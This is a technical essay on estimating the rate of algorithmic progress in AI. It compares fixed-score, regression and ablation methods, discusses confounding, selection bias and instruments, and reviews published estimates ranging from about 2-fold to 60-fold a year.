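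Estimates for language models are sensitive in the same way. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to match the performance of Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. Their fixed-score estimates for the capability index, described earlier, varied far more and had a median of about 10-fold a year.

They also reversed the method by tracking the best models within narrow bands of training compute. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Dividing the median by the Llama slope of 0.168 implies an 11-fold yearly reduction in required compute, close to the fixed-score median. This agreement is modest support at best, because both calculations use the same models and compute estimates.

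Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the fixed-score method to models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and most of the compute estimates come from Epoch AI. Some score thresholds gave very different rates from others.

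| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16.5-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1-fold |

The median over all the thresholds is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average that favours the thresholds he trusts most. It is 57-fold, which is the source of the 60 in the title. Taking other studies into account, he estimates 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

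The extreme rates arise when the first models to reach a score come out close together. A gap in compute then becomes a yearly rate through the formula

yearly reduction = (earlier compute / later compute)^(1/years between them)

If the models are a month apart, the exponent is 12, so the fivefold gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 becomes a rate of 5¹². The line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. As Scher points out, nobody had made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. The two companies had different methods and compute budgets. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rates for the four highest thresholds ranged from about 145 million to more than 10¹⁶. Those thresholds have no weight in his average, but the median rose to 70-fold.

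Errors in the compute estimates can also inflate the rate. The method uses the model with the lowest compute at each score, so it tends to select models whose compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of wrong entries for two small models. The chance of such an error also rises as more models come out, which can make the minimum fall even without progress. Missing estimates for closed models can inflate the rate too. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, which would have made the line less steep.

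A reader of the post argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their capability. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the reader withdrew that claim. The objection that the rates vary too widely to be reliable is harder to answer. Still, the two made similar forecasts for a score of 65. The most efficient model at that score in September 2025 had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected this requirement to fall 20-fold in a year, and the reader expected it to fall about 13-fold.

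### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase in the highest capability due to better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress can be observed from release dates, scores and compute, but frontier progress can't, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as how well a 2023 design would have performed with 2025 levels of compute.

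The two rates can differ considerably. Later developers know that a capability is achievable, may learn how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs. This can greatly reduce the resources needed to catch up without helping anyone build a more capable model than the best existing one. The first developer may also have wasted compute, in which case a more efficient competitor will appear to have made rapid progress.

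Scher, for example, compared two Qwen models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction a year. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering, and produced about 60 million tokens on the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore used in running the model instead. Scher chose both models because they were near the frontier of efficiency, so the pair shows what rate was possible but not what was typical.

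Catch-up progress is the relevant measure of how soon other developers could reproduce a dangerous capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and argues that limits on training compute would have to keep falling and might eventually become unworkable. But a catch-up rate may greatly overstate how much algorithms contribute to the best models, which is measured by frontier progress.

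### The range of estimates

The table converts the main estimates to yearly reductions in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The ranges are not all of the same kind.

| Source | Method | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Scaling law with time trend, images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time trend, text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (later 1.5 to 64) |
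| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slope within model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed score | 10-fold | 2 to 400 across scores |
| Scher | Fixed score | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across scores |

The later estimates are higher, but this does not show that progress sped up. The 2024 study covers only the main stage of training and measures loss, while the later studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements made after that stage. Developers may also have prepared their newer models for those benchmarks.

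In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" and that his guess might differ on another day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU knowledge test, which implies a lower rate of about 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho also finds 10-fold a year hard to reconcile with the similarity of many model designs, because it would amount to a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He suspects that better data and innovations that save more compute at larger scales explain much of the gain.

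Because the rate of efficiency gain is uncertain, estimates of algorithms' share of progress vary widely. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, a 10-fold yearly efficiency gain accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The share is 30% for a 2-fold gain and 71% for a 50-fold gain. Under Ho's interval, either compute or algorithms could therefore have contributed more than twice as much as the other.

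Other researchers have used quite different rates in their own work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets its baseline from a pool of estimates that includes both time-trend studies and a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of getting a fixed score from open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The paper treats the similar rates as agreement between measures of training and running costs, but the price estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold and could be close to the others by chance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6-fold estimate for algorithms and 4-fold growth in compute, which together would make effective compute grow 24-fold a year. It adopts a conservative 10-fold instead, which leaves 2.5-fold for algorithms if compute grows 4-fold.

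## When the drivers cause one another

The methods described so far treat compute, data and algorithms as separate inputs to capability. But developers pay for all three from the same budget, use compute to search for better algorithms, and decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. As a result, even a precise regression coefficient can measure something other than the effect the analyst wanted to estimate.

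### Common causes

Suppose a new funding round gives a company ten times more compute and also better data. The compute adds 5 points to its next model's score and the data adds 2. If funding has the same effects at other companies, a regression of scores on compute will show a gain of 7 points for each tenfold increase. That figure is right for predicting how a better-funded company's model will score, but too high for the effect of compute alone. Skilled researchers can distort the comparison in the same way, because they attract investors and also prepare better data.

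Adding data quality to the regression would bring the figure back to 5, but few datasets record it. Adding funding instead would also work if funding were the only reason compute and data rise together. Companies with the same funding would still have to buy different amounts of compute, because the regression would estimate compute's effect by comparing them.

Analysts usually control for release date instead. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls calendar time a prominent confounder, a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Newer models, for example, differ from older ones in both architecture and training data. Controlling for date removes only what changed for everyone and leaves the differences between companies that release models in the same month.

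The compute coefficient can be read as causal only if these differences are unrelated to compute, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. König and colleagues stress that observational data cannot test this condition, and they find that most researchers who compare public models have ignored the problem.

### Compute that pays for better algorithms

Compute also affects capability indirectly, because researchers use it to test algorithmic ideas. They train models with and without a new idea, and some ideas help only in large models. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

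Algorithmic quality is then a mediator, a variable through which compute affects the score. In a simple version,

score = b × log compute + d × algorithmic quality

algorithmic quality = m × log compute + other causes

The total effect of compute is b + dm. A regression that controls for algorithmic quality returns only b, the direct effect, because it compares models whose algorithms are equally good.

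Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast of time horizons on a model of this kind, and their figures show how large the indirect part could be. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and that experiments improve A:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−h) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and h measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^h. That rate can stay constant only if A^h grows as fast as E^λ, so A ends up growing λ/h times as fast as E on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute,

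growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/h) × growth of compute

where γ is the effect of training compute with algorithms held fixed.

They estimate γ at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/h from an essay on OpenAI. With fixed algorithms, ten times more training compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. If experimental compute also grows tenfold and researchers have time to use it, the horizon grows by a factor of 10^0.885, or about 7.7. On a log scale, controlling for algorithms would remove nearly half of compute's total effect.

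The 2.8 would be the right figure for a rule that capped the size of single training runs but left experiments alone, and the 7.7 would be right for a lasting chip shortage.

The value of 0.95 is weaker evidence for the indirect effect than it looks, because the calculation assumes that OpenAI's research inputs produced all of the gain in efficiency. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) divides a roughly threefold yearly gain by the growth of those inputs, a weighted combination of compute spending and staff. The calculation omits academic research, although OpenAI draws on it, and would give a positive number even if experiments had contributed nothing.

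Comparing companies is unlikely to separate the effects of compute from those of algorithmic progress. When one company's experiments yield a method that rivals copy, the rivals' models improve too. A regression with period effects then counts the benefit as shared algorithmic progress, even if compute made the experiments possible.

Controlling for a mediator can also create a new bias. Suppose two companies have equally good algorithms, but one had far less compute for experiments. It probably had better researchers, who may also have prepared better data. Comparing the two companies' models would then understate even the direct effect of compute.

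### Forecasting a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's reported spending plans up to 2030, holds the growth rate constant after that, and assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace. In this forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

The four-year delay mentioned earlier is for month-long tasks at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because progress towards them mostly happens after compute growth has slowed.

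The delay could be even longer. The forecast assumes that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, but the gains in the two model families level off slightly at the top of the range. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven, though they consider the evidence for levelling off weak.

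It could also be shorter if researchers can make progress without more compute. The 45% figure quoted earlier is one check on this, since it assumes that compute growth halves while staff keeps growing. The calculation uses a weight of 0.67 for staff in producing better algorithms and cites Ho and Whitfill, but they estimated 0.67 for compute. At the compute growth rate in their essay, the result is about 43% with the weights reversed and 47% with the weights they estimated, so the mistake hardly matters.

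Both versions use a formula in which compute and staff can partly replace each other, but how easily they can do so is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula that makes substitution harder, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold with today's compute. The article quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on both inputs together.

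### Compute chosen in response to algorithms

Developers test methods on small models before committing to a large training run. If the results influence the size of that run, compute is endogenous, meaning it is correlated with algorithmic quality that the analyst cannot see. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this affects a scaling law with a time trend, using the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as his example.

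That study's equation gives all developers the same algorithmic quality on a given date. Whitfill adds a term ε for how far a developer is ahead of or behind the trend:

D_eff = D × e^(g_D·t + ε)

As before, D is the number of training tokens and g_D the yearly growth in the efficiency of data use. By construction, ε averages zero and has no correlation with date. To shorten the algebra, Whitfill assumes that the model is very large and that no part of the loss is irreducible, so only the data term remains. Taking logarithms gives

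ln L = ln B − β ln D − βg_D·t − βε

An analyst who cannot observe ε regresses ln L on ln D and t alone. If developers whose unobserved algorithms are better also use more data, the extra data and the better algorithms both lower loss as D rises, and the regression attributes the whole effect to D.

Let s be the yearly growth of ln D and V the variance of ln D around its time trend. Define κ as the covariance of ln D and ε, divided by V. Whitfill's results for a large sample then become

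estimated β = β(1 + κ)

estimated yearly term = βg_D − βsκ

The estimated rate of progress is the second line divided by the first, which simplifies to

estimated g_D = (g_D + s)/(1 + κ) − s

The regression still estimates the total yearly fall in ln L correctly, at β(g_D + s), because ε has no time trend. Selection only changes how much of that fall is attributed to data and how much to algorithms. As with collinearity, only the total is reliable, but here a larger sample does not correct the split.

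Suppose datasets double every year (s = 0.7) and the efficiency of data use grows 2.5-fold a year (g_D = 0.9). The regression then estimates the yearly efficiency gain as only 1.9-fold if κ = 0.2, and as 3.7-fold if κ = −0.2.

Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε, provided that four conditions hold:

- datasets have grown over time;
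- more data lowers the loss;
- algorithms have improved;
- κ is greater than −1.

He considers the first three very mild. The last rules out extreme negative selection. At κ = −1 the estimated β is zero and the rate is undefined, and below −1, more data would seem to make models worse. The same argument applies to model size and its own hidden efficiency.

### Which way the bias runs

Whitfill sees reasons why the correlation could be positive or negative. Companies with strong data-engineering teams may also have the best algorithms, which would make the correlation positive and the published rate of progress too low. But a company with better algorithms may need less data to beat its competitors. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, and cared only about having the leading product, it would have no reason to collect more data. The correlation would then be negative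 and the published rate too high.

Algorithmic progress can also affect compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending, particularly when they improve the best models as well as making training cheaper. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that a training run cannot use methods discovered after it starts, so companies have a reason to shorten their runs when algorithms are improving quickly.

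Both arguments mainly concern the industry over time, whereas ε covers only differences between developers at the same date. They apply to Whitfill's theorem only if developers with better algorithms react differently from their rivals. Ho and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 fits the negative pattern, but one pair is weak evidence about the average correlation.

Whitfill used simulations to see how large the bias might be, keeping the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half the published estimate for data efficiency. He ran 1,000 simulations at each of a range of correlations between ε and ln D, drawing ε at random with a standard deviation equal to half the average progress accumulated since the base year.

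| Correlation between hidden quality and log data | True yearly progress | Estimated yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 45% | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 93% |

By the formula above, these results correspond to an error in β of only about a quarter in either direction. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on the spread he chose for ε, and nobody has measured that spread.

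### The ninefold overstatement

Whitfill also looks for signs of selection in the published exponents. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithms, hidden differences between developers cannot affect β. He estimates that β is then about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. Because the logarithmic rate of progress is the yearly term divided by β, an exponent nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 1.1-fold.

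He calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons. The factor also depends on which experimental fit he uses. The original fit, by Hoffmann and colleagues, put β at 0.28, which would make the factor seven.

Whitfill's own equations suggest a stronger objection. Selection that lowers β also raises the yearly term, and the ninefold figure corrects only for the first of these. Correcting for both, with the published estimate of 0.90 for g_D, gives

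true g_D = (0.04/0.37) × (0.90 + s) − s

This is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, but the results of his simulation imply that they grew more than twofold. If selection explained the whole gap between the exponents, algorithms would have been getting worse, which is hard to believe and contradicts a condition of the theorem. The calculation uses his simplified model without the parameter term, so it does not rule out a large bias. Still, something other than selection probably explains most of the gap.

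Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation in 2024. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, scaling laws with high and low exponents predict similar slopes, so they are hard to distinguish using these data. Ho and colleagues also considered whether leaving out the irreducible loss E had lowered their exponents, but versions with E gave very similar values. Their fit implies that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, close to the −0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. Kaplan's team trained its own models, so a low exponent can arise without selection by developers.

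In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho later called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods all point to fast progress and the results agree with what AI companies report. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use records of the same commercial models and could share a bias.

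Estimates of compute's effect within model families are better protected, because models in a family share algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used their within-family slope to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The interval excludes a rate of 1.1-fold, which is evidence against a ninefold overstatement, although the estimate uses a different outcome and partly different years than the 2024 study.

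### Instruments for compute

Whitfill suggests two solutions, experiments and instruments. An instrument is a variable that changes compute but has no other connection with the score. It must have a clear effect on compute, be unrelated to hidden algorithmic quality, and influence the score only through compute. The effect of compute is then

effect = Cov(instrument, score) / Cov(instrument, log compute)

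A supplier might decide by lottery which customers receive their chips late. If the delayed customers train with half as much compute as the others and their models score 1.5 points lower, the effect of compute is 1.5 points per halving, or about 5 points for a factor of ten. Unobserved differences in the quality of the customers' algorithms do not bias this estimate, because the lottery balances them across the two groups, apart from chance.

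The timing of the delay determines which effect the analyst measures. A delay just before the final training run, when the algorithms are already settled, shows the direct effect. A two-year delay also slows the experiments that would have improved the algorithms, so the same formula gives something closer to the total effect, though it misses any benefits that rivals share.

Real events rarely change compute at random, as a lottery would. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which should have reduced compute for Chinese developers compared with American ones. An analyst could check whether the gap in scores widened afterwards and divide the change in the score gap by the change in the compute gap. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the score gap would have followed its earlier course without the restrictions. That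 assumption is doubtful because funding, talent and access to rivals' models also changed.

Export controls may also affect algorithms. If scarcity pushes developers to look harder for efficient methods, their scores fall less than they would from the loss of compute alone, and the estimate of the direct effect of losing compute is too low. If scarcity also cuts the number of experiments they can run, their algorithms get worse and the estimate is too high. Stockpiled chips and data centres rented abroad make it hard to know how much compute the developers lost.

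An industry-wide chip shortage affects all companies at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period. Suppliers may also favour customers with more money or better prospects, so differences between companies during a shortage are not random. A late grid connection at one data centre would be a better instrument, since it has little to do with the quality of the owner's algorithms. But the owner might move chips from experiments or customer services to keep its main training run on schedule, and there may be too few such delays for a precise estimate.

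Training pauses are poor instruments when the developer chooses them. A company that stops training because a model is unexpectedly capable, or behaves dangerously, is reacting to the quality that the analyst cannot observe. Its researchers may also keep looking for better algorithms during the pause, perhaps using the freed chips. A pause caused by a power failure would be more informative.

No published study appears to have used an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of training compute on capability. The closest study, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), examines how easily research staff can replace compute. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how the ratio of research compute to staff varies with the ratio of wages to compute prices. The slope of this relationship is the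 elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, companies can readily replace one input with the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research.

A company's wages may rise because its researchers have become more productive, which could also change how much compute each of them uses. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the price ratio.

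| Version | Ordinary regression | With instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Research depends on total research compute | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.13 |

Using the instrument barely changes the results, but the choice of version reverses the conclusion. Local wages may not be a valid instrument, because the growth of AI companies can raise wages in the cities where they hire. The instrument is also rather weak in the second version, where its first-stage F-statistic is 9.9, just under the conventional minimum of 10.

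A more serious flaw in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. The second version also controls for training compute, so the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. Its estimate therefore reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices and provides almost no evidence about substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

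Researchers have had more success with natural experiments inside a single training run. König and colleagues describe a study of tokenisation, the splitting of text into pieces for a model to process. A tokeniser's vocabulary has an arbitrary size limit, so word fragments just inside the limit are much like those just outside it. Comparing the two groups shows how giving a fragment its own token affects the way the model treats it. This approach, called regression discontinuity, cannot measure the effect of training compute, because everything in a single run shares one compute budget.

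Ho and Whitfill propose creating the missing variation by randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group innovates. This would directly test whether compute leads to better algorithms. The experiment might be affordable at small scales, but testing whether the innovations work in frontier models would take as much compute as a frontier training run.

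## Experiments that change one driver at a time

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with historical records by training the models themselves. One team trains the old and new designs on the same data, over the same range of compute, so release dates, funding and differences between companies don't affect the comparison.

### How an ablation works

An ablation removes one component from a working model to see how much worse the model gets. To express the effect in compute, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

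1. Train the complete model on a fixed dataset and note the compute C at which it reaches a chosen loss.
2. Replace one component with its predecessor, readjust settings such as the learning rate (the size of each correction during training), and train again on the same data.
3. The altered model will usually have a higher loss at compute C. Give it more compute until it regains the chosen loss, at C′.
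4. Divide C′ by C to get the component's compute-equivalent gain.

In an ablation, the experimenter decides which models have a component, so its presence is unrelated to compute or data and the variance inflation factor is 1. But the result applies only to the scale of the experiment and the design from which the experimenter removed the component.

In an early experiment, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared whole image classifier designs from 2012 to 2019, instead of single components, on the same photographs. The best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. Together these give their 44-fold reduction in training operations.

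Training details affected the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer designs look two to four times more efficient.

Dividing the 44-fold gain among components proved harder. For one design, ShuffleNet, Hernandez and Brown credit at least 4.3-fold of the 25-fold gain to sparser connections, which leaves at most 5.8-fold for batch normalisation and residual connections together. Yet the inventors of batch normalisation had reported a 14-fold gain from it alone, on a different design and at a higher accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the model did not learn. Judged by that ablation alone, batch normalisation's gain would be infinite,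 because the rest of the design depended on it.

### Removing the parts of a Transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues carried out the most detailed ablations of language models so far, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. They reverted one component at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

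| Component reverted | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU to GeLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary to sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before to after each step | Keeps the signals at a manageable size | 1.87 |
| Cosine to older schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |
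| AdamW to SGD | Updates the parameters | 1.67 |

The study also tested a "Retro Transformer" that combined the older activation function, encoding, normalisation and schedule. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro version. Similarly, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an older LSTM design, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

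An ablation measures what a component adds when everything else is already in place, as a regression does for the last driver entered. If the components work better together, removing any one of them also makes the others less effective, and multiplying the ablation results counts that loss several times. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) describes the old and new Transformers as two packages, each made of parts that worked particularly well together.

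The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted across models of different sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. On that basis, multiplying the single gains would give about 7.8, which would overstate the total by a third instead of nearly threefold.

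The gains are small in either case. The paper also uses published estimates of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. The historical estimate by Ho and colleagues was 22,000, so small experiments leave a gap of nearly 300-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

The gap could be smaller in large models if some innovations are scale-dependent, which means that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Two power laws with different slopes show how this works. Let R be the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the minimum that no model can beat, and suppose that

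new design: R = a × C^(−0.100)

old design: R = b × C^(−0.075)

The new design halves R with each thousandfold increase in compute, and the old one needs about a ten-thousandfold increase. To find the gain, set the two expressions equal and solve for the compute that the old design would need:

C_old = constant × C_new^(0.100/0.075)

gain = C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(1/3)

If the gain is 10 when the new design uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, the rest of the table follows.

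| Reducible loss | Compute, new design | Compute, old design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 1.50 | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 100 |
| 0.75 | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |

If the slopes were equal, the gain would be 10 in every row.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. But the modern and retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as each other, and so did models trained with Adam and SGD. The small improvements within the Transformer therefore seem to give roughly constant gains as compute grows.

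A second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The older advice sacrificed little efficiency at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but more at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from scaling laws, without measuring it directly, that switching to the newer advice improved efficiency less than 10-fold for most budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

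They then extended their fitted curves to the leading training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Much of the commentary on the paper quotes the November 2025 version, but they have since revised several results.

| | November 2025 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Small scale, all changes together | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Small scale, single gains multiplied | 16.66 | 21.7 |
| 2023 scale, LSTM to early Transformer | 725 | 352 |
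| 2023 scale, Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2023 scale, other changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2023 scale, total | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300 in the current version, which is 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The revision lowered the total but made the small-scale gain slightly larger. It also widened the gap between the total and the historical estimate of 22,000 from about threefold to 6.5-fold. Byrnes had found the earlier agreement puzzling because the paper leaves out innovations that should have contributed to the historical trend, such as those that make long contexts practical. With the lower total, those innovations could account for more of the historical gain.

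### No unique split between compute and algorithms

When the gain from a new design depends on compute, the two drivers interact, and part of the improvement occurs only if both change. In the example above, moving from the old design at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the new design at 10²² FLOP reduces the reducible loss from 3.57 to 0.75, or 2.25 halvings.

| Order of change | Credit to compute | Credit to design |
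|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then design | 1.50 halvings | 0.75 halvings |
| Design first, then compute | 2.00 halvings | 0.25 halvings |

The new design accounts for 33% of the improvement in the first row and 11% in the second. More compute alone would have given 1.5 halvings, and the new design alone 0.25. The remaining 0.5 required both. More data would not help assign this 0.5 to one driver, since the example already specifies both curves exactly. With collinearity, by contrast, a definite split exists but is hard to estimate. The Shapley method would give each driver half of the 0.5, which is again a convention.

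The new design's share of the improvement also depends on the starting point. If the developer had started at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the share would have been between 33% and 50%, because the design's advantage was already larger at that scale.

Anyone who uses effective compute implicitly chooses which driver changes first. The new model in the example matches an old-design model with 10²⁵ FLOP, so effective compute has grown a billionfold in the old design's terms. The new design accounts for three of those nine factors of ten, or 33%, the same share as when compute changes first. In the new design's terms, the starting model was worth about 10^15.25 FLOP, and the new design's share of the growth is 11%. The total of 3,360 for language models is in the LSTM's terms, which likewise give algorithms a larger share.

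An experiment with logic solvers shows how large an interaction can be. These programs search for values that make a logical formula true, a task known as SAT. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved by the three solvers in each group.

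| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 53 | 94 |
| 2019 computer | 80 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues mainly compare new solvers on the old computer with old solvers on the new computer. They conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, because the new solvers did slightly better. But across all four combinations, the new computer's share of the gain depends on which solvers it runs. It adds 27 solved problems with old solvers and 97 with new ones, which is 20% or 70% of the total gain of 138. The shares differ because about half of the total gain required both changes.

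Fichte and colleagues warn that a different set of problems might give different percentages. The newest combination also solved nearly all 200 problems, so a harder set could have shown a larger interaction. But testing every combination of old and new versions of both drivers at least shows how much of the credit is open to dispute.

### Progress relative to what?

A scale-dependent innovation can produce a steady trend in measured efficiency long after developers adopt it. In the example with two power laws, suppose a company keeps using the new design unchanged while its compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The gain over the old design then rises by a factor of 4.2^(1/3), or about 1.6, every year.

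Gundlach and colleagues report almost the same figure for language models. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithm and differ only in compute, which grows at the historical rate for leading models. Relative to an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year. Relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

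Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that the historical estimate of roughly threefold a year is mostly an artefact of its method. One reader of his post objected that after 2018 the historical dataset includes many models with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should in principle show no progress, although collinearity makes its results noisy. But with fixed exponents, the regression could still attribute part of a gain that grows with compute to the date. Byrnes has identified a plausible source of error, but neither side has shown how much of the historical trend it explains.

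The choice of reference matters most for forecasts. If compute stopped growing, the 63% annual gain relative to an LSTM would stop at once, because the series contains no new ideas, but a forecaster who read it as steady algorithmic progress would expect it to continue. Small developers would also see much less of the measured gain. The November version estimated total progress at only about 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, but thousands-fold for the leading models of 2023.

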